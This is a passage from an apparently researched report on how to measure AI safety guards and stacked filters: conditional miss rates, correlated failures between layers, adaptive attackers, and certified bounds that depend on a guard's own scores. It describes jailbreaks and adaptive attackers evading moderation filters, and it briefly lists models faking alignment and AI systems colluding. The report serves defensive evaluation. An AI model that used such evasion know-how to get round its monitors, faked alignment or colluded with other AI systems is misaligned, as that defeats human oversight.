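| 0.1% | 96 | 5,994 | 1.6% | 0.03 |

The guard misses 4% of harmful requests in all three rows, and only the traffic changes. The last row probably overstates false alarms, because the harmless prompts in the test were deliberately close to harmful topics. But even if the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic were 1%, precision in that row would be about 9%. Operators can use precision to estimate what share of blocks will hit innocent users, while safety credit depends on the miss rate. F1 combines the two and can't be compared between datasets with different shares of harmful text.

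Artificial Analysis compared guards on 7,232 prompts from three datasets and ranked them by average F1, weighting each dataset equally. The datasets include ToxicChat and XSTest. In XSTest, 44% of the prompts are unsafe, and the safe ones contain words that often appear in unsafe prompts. This makes the average hard to interpret, but Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity (the share of harmless prompts allowed), which are more useful for assigning credit. It scored only prompts, so the comparison provides no evidence about output filters. Some guards need a written policy each time they run, and Artificial Analysis wrote one for them. A company with a different policy would probably get different error rates. NVIDIA, whose guards are in the comparison, was a partner in the project, though Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently.

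### Thresholds and calibration

A guard usually produces a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it blocks. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 can be a mistake, because it may miss many more harmful requests than another threshold would. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guards, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in a strict and a loose setting, on several public benchmarks. On harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had a higher F1 in the loose setting (83.7 out of 100) than in the strict one (76.5), but it missed 22% of harmful requests in the loose setting and 5% in the strict one.

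A guard is *calibrated* if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of texts scored 0.8 are harmful. Akinrele and Gowda point out that a badly calibrated guard can rank attacks above harmless prompts on average and still leave many attacks below the threshold. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, measured ranking and calibration separately, using a detector that reads a model's internal signals before the model answers. On data like its training data, the detector scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 98.5% of the time. On another collection, WildJailbreak, this fell to a still useful 85%, but the average gap between scores and real frequencies grew from 4.5 to 36.6 percentage points. A threshold set to limit false alarms on the original harmless prompts caught only 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, while one fitted to the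 new data would have caught 25%. An operator who moves a guard to a new product without resetting its threshold may therefore lose most of the guard's protection.

### The same guard on different data

The results of Liu and colleagues for Llama Guard 3-8B, a later version of Meta's guard, vary a lot between collections of labelled answers.

| Answers from | F1, Llama Guard 3-8B | F1, Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) |
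|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| HarmBench | 84.8 | 87.1 |
| WildGuard | 70.7 | 79.3 |
| BeaverTails | 67.7 | 86.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 44.9 | 70.9 |

A company would think Llama Guard was a good filter if it tested only on HarmBench, but would look for another if it used SafeRLHF. Every guard did worse on SafeRLHF than on HarmBench, so part of the gap comes from the data. The share of harmful answers may differ, or the labellers may have used a broader definition of harm. But Llama Guard lost 40 points and Qwen3Guard lost only 16, so the size of the drop also depends on the guard. Over all five collections, Llama Guard 3-8B missed 46% of the harmful answers.

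Liu and colleagues' own guard has the highest average score in their comparison, but they trained it on the training portions of four of the nine benchmarks. The score therefore probably slightly overstates how well the guard would perform on a company's own traffic, which has no training portion.

An even wider test gave worse results. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, ran three open guards on 13 datasets covering harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract information and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The guards had average miss rates of 46% to 59% and average false-alarm rates of 6% to 10%. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 46%, up from 5% or 22% of harmful requests in the other comparison. Some of these datasets may contain attacks that the guards were not designed to catch, which could explain the high miss rates. The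 misses still matter to a company that relies on one of these guards to stop all of these attacks.

For prompt injection, even the ranking of detectors depends on the test prompts. Akinrele and Gowda trained several detectors on the same data and tested them on different mixtures of attacks and harmless prompts. DeBERTa, a neural text classifier, did best on a broad set of harmful and ordinary prompts, but a simple method that weighs individual words beat it on a set whose harmless prompts contained attack-like wording. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, DeBERTa caught 94% of attacks from the sources it had trained on and 52% of those in the broad set of new prompts. The training set had only 694 prompts, which may explain some of this drop. But results also varied for LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf product that the researchers hadn't trained. Its F1 (averaged over the harmful and harmless classes)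 was 0.72 on one injection benchmark and 0.45 on the one with attack-like harmless prompts, where it caught 0.3% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A miss rate for prompt injection therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the type of attack, the harmless prompts and the permitted false-alarm rate.

### The miss rate that earns credit

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model complies with a harmful request and the guard then misses the answer. By the definition of conditional probability,

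delivered harm = P(model complies) × P(guard misses, given that the model complied).

Without the guard, the rate of delivered harm would be P(model complies). The guard divides that rate by 1 / P(guard misses, given that the model complied), which is its safety credit. This formula does not use the guard's miss rate on a public benchmark.

In the example of 1,000 harmful requests, the model complied with 5% and the guard missed 10% of those answers, so delivered harm was 0.5%, or five harmful answers. An evaluator who had only a benchmark miss rate of 2% would have predicted 5% × 2% = 0.1%, or one harmful answer, and credited the guard with a fiftyfold reduction instead of the actual tenfold reduction.

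There are two reasons to expect such a gap. First, the model's training has already removed the answers to blatant requests, so the answers left for the guard to catch come from requests the model failed to recognise as harmful. A guard trained on examples similar to the model's may well fail on the same requests. Second, a guard trained on older, cruder text has seen few answers like those from models with strong safety training. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the harmful part of such a model's answer can be brief and in the middle, and that the answer may end with safe remarks.

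Luo and colleagues found a gap of this kind for filters that check prompts. They sent 100 disguised harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 27 of them got harmful answers. A filter set to a false-alarm rate of about 5% blocked 31 of the 73 failed attempts but only 4 of the 27 successful ones, so most of the prompts it blocked were ones the model would have refused anyway. Multiplying the 27% success rate by the filter's overall miss rate of 65% suggests that about 18% of the prompts would still get harmful answers, but the actual figure was 23%.

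The size of this effect is very uncertain with only 27 successes, and an automated judge decided which attacks had succeeded. On the same 100 prompts, Llama Guard's scores were almost unrelated to success, so its overall miss rate would have been a fair estimate of its miss rate on successful attacks. The effect was reversed in Xin and colleagues' results for one type of attack on Mistral-7B, another small open model, where Llama Guard's check of the prompt missed 22% of the successful attempts and 58% of the failed ones. Perhaps some prompts were so garbled that neither the model nor the guard understood them. The conditional miss rate can be higher or lower than the overall rate, so evaluators have to measure it.

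Xin and colleagues also report that the two Llama models they tested were harder to jailbreak, and that the jailbreaks that worked were harder to detect. The second finding would be bad news for anyone adding a guard to a well-trained model, but the evidence for it is weak. The pass rate counts every harmful prompt that no filter flagged, including those the model refused. A refusal gives an output filter nothing to flag, so a model that refuses more will tend to have a higher pass rate even if its rare failures are easy to detect.

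### Testing on the model's own answers

An evaluator can't estimate the conditional rate using text from another model, because that text doesn't show which requests the model protected by the guard complies with or what its answers look like. A larger benchmark reduces the random error but doesn't fix this problem. The evaluator needs harmful answers from the protected model.

Li and colleagues built StreamGuardBench for this purpose. They sent prompts from four safety datasets to ten open models, five text-only and five that also accept images, and kept each model's answers separate. Another language model, Kimi-K2, labelled most of the 268,000 prompt-and-answer pairs under a written policy. The researchers compared samples of its labels with human judgments and revised the policy until the labels and judgments agreed well enough.

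Llama Guard 3 did badly on these native answers. Its F1 was 48 on Qwen3-8B's answers to WildGuard prompts, compared with the 71 that Liu and colleagues measured on the answers supplied with the WildGuard dataset. On answers to prompts from S-Eval, another safety dataset, it was 25. Different labels and a different share of harmful answers could explain part of the fall, so these figures don't isolate the effect of native text. A training experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained their own guard, Kelp, on answers from one model and tested it on answers from another. When tested on Qwen3-8B's answers, Kelp did almost as well after training on answers from the closely related Qwen3-14B as after training on Qwen3-8B's own, but noticeably worse after training on Llama 3.1 8B's. A developer who replaces the main model should therefore measure the guard again, even if the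 guard hasn't changed.

The same paper's results let us estimate the conditional miss rate directly. Without protection, 16.5% of the model's answers to WildGuard prompts were harmful. When Kelp checked the finished answers and the researchers replaced flagged ones with a refusal, 3.1% were still harmful. The implied conditional miss rate is 3.1 / 16.5, or about 19%, and the safety credit is a factor of about five. When Kelp could block at any token, the harm rate was 2.0%, which implies a conditional miss rate of about 12%. These figures are for public prompts with one fixed answer each, so they don't cover users who try again or who know about the guard.

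The conditional miss rate is hard to measure on good models because they produce few harmful answers. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 harmful answers with no misses. This takes about 6,000 harmful requests if the model complies with 5% of them, and about 300,000 if it complies with 0.1%. A helpful-only version of the model would quickly produce 300 harmful answers in the right style, but most of them would answer requests that the released model refuses, so they would not be a representative sample of the released model's harmful answers.

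Once the guard is in service, the operator may be unable to check it. Faulkner and colleagues explain that contracts and privacy rules often forbid staff to read customers' prompts, so nobody can label the guard's decisions as right or wrong. The researchers instead gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples from other datasets and asked it to predict whether each decision was correct. For the weakest guard, its predictions were right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming that the guard was always right. For Qwen3Guard, however, the method beat that assumption on only six of the 13 datasets. Faulkner and colleagues are cautious about the method, and its estimates are better for finding suspicious decisions than for calculating credit.

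### Filters inside the full pipeline

Jailbreak studies have often made the opposite mistake of testing models without filters. Xin and colleagues put filters before and after the model and counted which attempts got past both. Without a filter, one type of attack got harmful answers from Mistral-7B 98% of the time. With Llama Guard checking the prompts and answers, only 8% of all attempts passed both checks, so at most 8% could have given the user a harmful answer. Someone who read only the 98% figure would greatly overestimate the risk from a service that uses such a filter.

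The paper's broader claim, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack it tested, is less impressive than it sounds because Prompt Guard, one of the filters with the highest detection rates, also flagged every harmless prompt. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model used as a filter, produced a more convincing result. It usually let through fewer than 5% of attempts and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless prompts.

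These attacks targeted the model alone and weren't designed to avoid filters. In a small additional experiment, Xin and colleagues let an automated attacker adapt to OpenAI's moderation filter. Without the filter, attacks succeeded 97.6% of the time. With it, an attacker that ignored the filter succeeded 28.4% of the time, and one that adapted to it succeeded 88.3% of the time. In this setting, the filter's credit fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.1. The adaptive attacker needed about 70% more rounds on average, so the filter did make attacks take more effort, but not enough to stop a determined person. An evaluator who wants to credit a filter against deliberate misuse has to test it with attackers who know about it.

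### The price of a low miss rate

Any guard can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, so a miss rate has to be reported with a false-alarm rate. Akinrele and Gowda report how many attacks each detector catches at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which is a better basis for comparison than F1. Catching more attacks can mean blocking many more harmless prompts. When Luo and colleagues loosened their limit on false alarms, the filter blocked 30% of the successful attacks instead of 15%, but its actual false-alarm rate rose from 5.7% to 11.1%.

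The test by Xin and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many more harmless requests a filter blocks for each additional harmful answer it prevents. Llama Guard missed 4% of harmful prompts with a false-alarm rate of 6%, and o3 missed 1% with a false-alarm rate of 14%. In a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, o3 would catch 30 more harmful requests than Llama Guard and block about 80,000 more harmless ones. If the model behind the filter complies with only 5% of harmful requests, those 30 catches would prevent one or two harmful answers, or one for about every 53,000 additional harmless requests blocked. That number would be lower on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer prompts about bombs and suicide than this test, and higher if the model would have refused most of the extra requests o3 caught. The o3 filter also took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per exchange,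 while Llama Guard took less than a twentieth of a second.

This trade-off would be clearly unreasonable for preventing an insult but might be reasonable for preventing help with a pathogen. Artificial Analysis similarly advises that consumer chat and creative tools should lean towards letting harmless prompts through, while clinical tools and child safety should lean towards catching everything. One company can do both by using a strict threshold only for its most dangerous subjects. A fallback model further reduces the harm from false alarms because wrongly blocked users still get an answer. But false alarms will still most affect people with legitimate work near the dangerous subjects, so evaluators should also measure the false-alarm rate on harmless questions from biologists and security researchers.

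## Combining the failure rates of several layers

Because a stricter threshold blocks more harmless users, a company may prefer to add a second safeguard instead of tightening the first. If each of two filters misses 5% of harmful requests, it seems natural to multiply the rates and conclude that 0.25% get past both. This is the *product rule*. For layers with miss rates *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, any of which can block a request by itself,

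P(all layers miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ.

The product of the failure rates shrinks quickly with each added layer. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the product rule gives a joint failure rate of one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail on the same occasions, the joint rate is still 10%, the same as for a single technique.

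The rule holds only if the misses are *independent*, meaning that the second layer's miss rate on requests that got past the first layer (its conditional miss rate) equals its miss rate on all requests. This assumption can be false even if two teams build the filters separately, because both filters handle the same requests.

### Some requests are harder than others

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each output, a method called *N-version programming*. In a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee explained why separately written versions usually do not fail independently.

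Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a layer misses input *x*. In the NASA model, this is the proportion of all the programs that programmers might have written for the job that would fail on *x*. For filters, it is the proportion of all the filters a developer might have built by the same method that would miss *x*. If the developer builds two of them separately, both miss a given input with probability *q*(*x*)². An evaluator wants the average of this over all inputs, which is E[*q*²]. Since the variance of *q* is defined as Var(*q*) = E[*q*²] − E[*q*]²,

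P(both miss) = E[*q*]² + Var(*q*).

The first term is the product rule. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all requests are equally hard to catch. Otherwise, two layers of the same kind will, on average, fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 instead of 0.25.

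The gap is small for the coins because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. For filters, the difficulty of catching a request probably varies much more. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are blatant and each filter misses 0.1% of them, while the other 10% are well disguised and each filter misses half. Suppose also that the two filters miss any given request independently. Each filter's average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.26%. The true joint rate is 0.9 × (0.1%)² + 0.1 × (50%)², or 2.5%, nearly ten times as high.

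Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, write the same result in a form that is more convenient for assigning credit:

P(second misses, given that the first missed) = E[*q*] + Var(*q*) / E[*q*].

In the example, the second filter misses 49% of what gets past the first, because nearly all of it is well disguised. An evaluator who used the 5.09% miss rate from testing the second filter alone would credit it with a twentyfold reduction in harm, when it provides a twofold one.

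The error gets much worse with more layers of the same kind.

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate by the product rule | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.09% | 5.09% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.50% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 0.000034% | 0.31% |

The third layer halves the joint failure rate. The developer could get the same improvement by keeping two layers and reducing one filter's miss rate on disguised requests from 50% to 25%. Catching more of the blatant requests, which make up 90% of the total, would make almost no difference.

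Even less variation in difficulty can make the calculation wrong. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a population of programs in which no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail, and about 99% of inputs cause none to fail. An average version fails twice in 10,000 runs. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion by majority vote takes five versions under the independence model, but 17 under theirs. They had to invent the distribution of difficulty for this calculation because nobody had measured a real one.

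With majority voting, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely on any input where more than half of all possible versions fail. Most stacks of filters avoid this problem. A request usually has to get past every filter, so an extra filter can't let more harm through unless it interferes with the others, though it can block more harmless requests. Three filters that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block up to 3%, or only 1% if they all make the same mistakes. Similar filters add less protection than the product rule predicts, but they also block fewer harmless requests than filters that make different mistakes.

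### Layers of different kinds

The result is more hopeful if the layers work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. If *q*A(*x*) and *q*B(*x*) are the chances that layers A and B miss input *x*, then

P(both miss) = E[*q*A] × E[*q*B] + Cov(*q*A, *q*B).

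The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the combined failure rate of the two layers is lower than the product rule gives.

In the example above, suppose the second filter has the same miss rates as before, but a different tenth of the requests is hard for it. On each of the two hard tenths, one filter misses half and the other misses 0.1%. The joint miss rate is then about 0.01%, roughly 250 times lower than for two filters with the same hard tenth. Testing each filter separately can't distinguish the two cases, because each filter's overall miss rate is 5.09% in both.

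One argument for combining a text classifier with something like a sandbox is that a cleverly worded request may fool the classifier, but its wording doesn't change which files a sandboxed program can open. A second text classifier from another supplier may differ less from the first than it appears to, because both judge the same words.

The formulas describe averages over all the layers that somebody could have built. Two actual filters with fixed thresholds either catch or miss each request, and a particular pair may miss more or fewer of the same requests than the average pair. In their review of this research, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude that independence can't be assumed, so assessors have to find out how dependent the layers in the actual system are, which is hard.

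### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the independence assumption in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write the same program for a simple anti-missile system and did not allow them to discuss the work with each other. The program reads radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

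Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that revisits the data, reports that at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

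One pair of programs shows how strong the dependence could be. A program from California failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which a program from Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely never have failed on the same input.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which is also the assumption behind the variance formula. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

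The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, the development process casual and the testing inadequate. They pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, which found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had never tested for independence, and that their own programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

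Their best reply was that counting identical faults was the wrong test. In their data, programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the code. Similarly, two guards that share no code or training data could miss the same request for different reasons. Having different suppliers or different known bugs is therefore weak evidence that two safeguards will fail separately.

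In Knight and Leveson's data, redundancy clearly helped, but less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote among three, about 17 times lower. Based on the published failure counts, independent failures would have given the vote a rate of about 0.000001, more than 600 times lower than a single program's. Anyone relying on the product rule would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

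### Failures with a common cause

A single condition can also make several layers fail together, regardless of how hard the input is. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

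A simple way to include such failures is the *beta-factor model*. It divides the failure rate *Q* of each layer into two parts. A fraction β of the failures comes from causes that defeat all the layers at once, and the rest comes from causes particular to that layer. For two layers with the same rate,

P(both fail) = β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)².

If each layer fails 1% of the time and β is 10%, two layers fail together 0.108% of the time, about 11 times as often as the product rule predicts. A third layer would reduce this only to 0.1001%, while the product rule would give 0.0001%. Adding layers can never bring the joint rate below β*Q*. To go lower, the company has to remove the shared cause, for example by running the filters on separate servers.

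β is hard to choose. Engineers may have years of failure records for valves and pumps, but a newly assembled stack of filters has none. The model also assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer completely, which fits a power cut better than a well-disguised request. In the earlier example with two filters, β would have to be about 48% to give the right joint rate of 2.5%. With that β, the model predicts that a third filter would hardly help, when it would actually halve the joint rate. The beta-factor model is therefore better suited to outages and configuration errors, and the variance formula to hard inputs, though a real stack is exposed to both kinds of problem.

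### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

The 1986 experiment used human programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with AI coding agents and the same specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined 23 language models with five agent programs, such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

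Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected under independence. The failures came from a small number of recurring bugs, many of them in hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. They also spanned agents and languages. Shape of Code counted joint failures within each language separately and found 426 inputs for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Given the total of 429, at least 416 inputs must have defeated two or more programs in all three languages, so changing the programming language did almost nothing to make programs fail on different inputs.

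Voting still helped on average. An average single program failed 387 times in a million runs, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more often than an average single program. Whether redundancy was worth having depended on which three programs were in the group, and the only way to find out was to run them on the same inputs.

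These figures are for code and may not hold for guard classifiers, but they make it hard to assume that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Ron and colleagues give overlapping training data and related model lineages as possible reasons for the shared failures. Both would apply even more strongly to a guard built from the same model family as the system it protects, such as Llama Guard in front of a Llama model.

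There is little direct evidence on whether a safeguard shares the blind spots of a model from the same family. In the small test by Luo and colleagues, Llama Guard showed no clear sign of sharing Llama 3.1 8B's blind spots. A shared family is a good reason to measure the dependence between the two layers' failures, but it doesn't show how large it is.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in a different way. They took seven techniques for making AI systems safe and judged, from the literature and by argument, which of seven unfavourable conditions could defeat each one. The conditions are:

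- developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost in money or performance
- AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with each other
- narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging a task is not much easier than doing it
- good behaviour in training generalises in a dangerous way

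| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 | 0 |
| RLAIF | Another AI gives the ratings, following written rules | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
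| Representation engineering | Developers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the result | 2 | 0 |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six conditions, including all five that threaten RLHF. A company that used all three techniques would have three layers, but all three could fail under five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. Nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art system, so this combination is a suggestion for research, and a company could not claim credit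 for it as a safety measure today.

The counts are rough. A cross in Dung and Mai's table means that a technique has a real chance of failing under some condition, but the table doesn't give the probability, so a joint failure rate can't be calculated. Some entries are also debatable. The table has no cross for iterated amplification under deception or collusion, yet Dung and Mai warn in the text that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory and left monitoring out of it, though they consider monitoring a promising addition because it differs so much from the training methods. That fits the covariance formula, which favours layers with different weaknesses, but the benefit still needs to be measured.

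### Attackers who look for the overlap

The joint miss rates above are averages over some mix of inputs, but an attacker chooses which inputs to send and has no reason to choose a typical mix. In the example of two similar filters, someone who sends only well-disguised requests gets past both 25% of the time, ten times the average rate. If both filters always miss even one request, an attacker who finds it will succeed every time, however rare such requests are in ordinary traffic. A low correlation on ordinary inputs therefore puts no upper limit on an attacker's success rate.

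OscarD goes further, claiming that a sufficiently capable attacker may be able to defeat any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. No collection of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would keep out a state's hackers, so it may be better to build one very secure layer than many mediocre ones. Chris Leong, a commenter on the post, compares weak layers to a row of six children in front of a tank. The warning is fair for stacks of similar filters. In the experiment by Xin and colleagues, one filter's credit almost disappeared once the attacker adapted to it, and a second filter with the same weaknesses would probably have helped little.

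The objection applies less to layers with different weaknesses. In the example where each filter finds a different tenth of the requests hard, the attacker's best choice gets past both only 0.05% of the time, compared with 25% for the two similar filters. To assess protection against attackers, an evaluator needs the joint miss rate on the worst input, which the average covariance doesn't provide. That rate is hard to measure because testers may not find the worst input before an attacker does.

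Layers can also help without stopping an attack outright. OscarD points out that they can delay attackers, raise their costs and alert the defender. The effect of an alert is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failed attempt gets the account closed with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

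*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

Without monitoring, *d*, the share of failed attempts that lead to account closure, is zero, and a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If *d* is 50%, an attacker with a 25% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding before the account is closed, and one with a 0.05% chance per attempt has about a 0.1% chance. Account closure is much more useful when the other layers stop nearly everything, because the attacker then has to fail many times before succeeding.

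This benefit depends on how easily an attacker can start again. With ten accounts, the chance of success rises from 40% to over 99% in the first case and from 0.1% to about 1% in the second. Monitoring can also react only to attempts that some layer detects. A request that gets past every layer on the first try raises no alarm, and neither does practice on a copy of the filter outside the company's service. An evaluator can report the delay and effort directly, as the number of attempts, hours of work or closed accounts that a successful attack required, but it would be a mistake to convert them into a lower miss rate.

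### Testing the layers together

An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by sending the same harmful inputs through all the layers and counting how many get past every one. With 1,000 requests and the two similar filters in the example, both filters would catch about 923, only the first would catch 26, only the second would catch 26, and neither would catch 25. The joint miss rate is therefore 2.5%. The counts also show what each filter contributes, since removing either would roughly double the misses to 51.

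To get these counts, the evaluator has to run every layer on every request, even when an earlier layer would block it. Normal operation doesn't produce this information, because a request that the input filter blocks never reaches the model, so the output filter has no answer to check. In a closed test environment, the developer can record the input filter's decision and let the model answer anyway. The evaluator should then run the system again in its normal configuration, since some failures appear only when the layers actually pass requests to each other.

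The result still depends on the mix of requests. If 30% of the test requests were well disguised instead of 10%, the same two filters would have a joint miss rate of 7.5%. Reporting the joint rate for each type of request is therefore better than publishing one average. For deliberate misuse, the testers should try to defeat all the layers together, with account monitoring switched on. The most useful result is how many testers succeeded and how much effort they needed.

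The miss rate that a joint test can support will usually be higher than the one multiplication gives. If none of 1,000 requests gets past all the layers, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate for such requests is below about 0.3%. To confirm the rate of one in ten billion from the ten-technique example, an evaluator would need about 30 billion requests without a joint miss. The product rule can still help a developer plan a system, but evaluators shouldn't give safety credit for a rate that nobody could check.

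The labels for the test must also come from a source other than the safeguards. Popov and Littlewood warn that some kinds of testing make each version of a program more reliable but the versions less diverse. Their example is back-to-back testing, in which programmers run two versions on the same inputs and investigate where the outputs differ. A company does something similar if its reviewers look only at requests on which two guards disagree. The reviewers will correct many mistakes that only one guard makes, and both guards' individual miss rates will fall. But they will never see a request that both guards allowed, so the joint miss rate may not improve.

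## Guarantees that rest on another tool's verdict

A mathematical guarantee can also depend on a safeguard's own labels. Some researchers prove that a system's risk stays below a stated limit with, for example, 95% confidence. The proof may be correct even if the limit applies only to a guard classifier's scores. A reader who takes "risk" to mean harm would then credit the system with safety that nobody has measured.

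### How a certified bound works

Many of these guarantees use *conformal* methods, which draw conclusions about new cases from a sample of earlier ones without assuming anything about how the model works internally. The evaluator collects calibration prompts like those the system will receive, chooses a risk function that scores each answer from 0 to 1, and fixes the system's settings, including the threshold at which the safeguard intervenes. The evaluator then runs the prompts, averages the risk, and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound on the average risk for new prompts.

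*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies this procedure to a system that writes its answer one claim at a time, each about a sentence long. After each claim, a guard classifier scores the text so far. The system deletes the claim and writes another unless the "safe" score exceeds the score for every danger category by a set margin. If the system gets stuck, it randomly disturbs the model's stored internal state to get more varied text.

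The risk function is one minus the probability of "safe" that the guard gives to the answer. By default the guard is Llama Guard 3-8B, the model that missed 46% of harmful answers in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. If the *N* calibration answers have an average score of *R̂*, and the evaluator accepts a probability δ that the bound is wrong, the bound is the smaller of the two values of *b* that solve

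*h*(*R̂*, *b*) = ln(1/δ) / *N*  and  P(Bin(*N*, *b*) ≤ ⌈*N* *R̂*⌉) = δ / *e*,

where *h*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), and Bin(*N*, *b*) is the number of heads in *N* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *b*.

Suppose 500 calibration answers have an average score of 2%, and δ is 5%. The two equations give 3.9% and 3.8%, so the bound is 3.8%. With 5,000 answers and the same average, the bound would be about 2.5%.

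As printed, the theorem seems to guarantee that an individual answer will score below the bound with probability 1 − δ, but the inequalities in its proof concern the expected score. If one answer in ten scored 30% and the rest scored zero, the average would be 3%, within the example's 3.8% bound, but a tenth of the answers would be far above it. The theorem therefore establishes, with at least 95% confidence, that Llama Guard would give the system's answers an average score of at most 3.8% on prompts from the same source as the calibration prompts.

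An evaluator who picks the best of many settings after seeing the results must not quote its bound as if it were the only one tested. A second theorem deals with this by dividing δ among the candidates. With 20 candidate settings and a total δ of 5%, each must pass at 0.25%. Kang and colleagues used this method with a limit of 10%, and the average scores of all the settings they tested stayed below it.

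The test used two collections of harmful requests, with added strings of text that an algorithm had optimised to jailbreak the model. The observed risk stayed close below the bound, which is good evidence that the statistics work. But the observed risk was also an average of guard scores (from ShieldGemma-9B, another guard, in the main comparison). If the guard had given low scores to dangerous answers, the bound and the observed risk would both have been too low but would still have agreed. The attack strings also targeted the model, not the guard, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who try to fool both.

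Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends heavily on the external classifier's quality and coverage, and that new kinds of requests or attacks could invalidate it. These limits are serious for a safeguard against misuse, because attackers don't draw their prompts from the calibration set.

### From flagged answers to harmful ones

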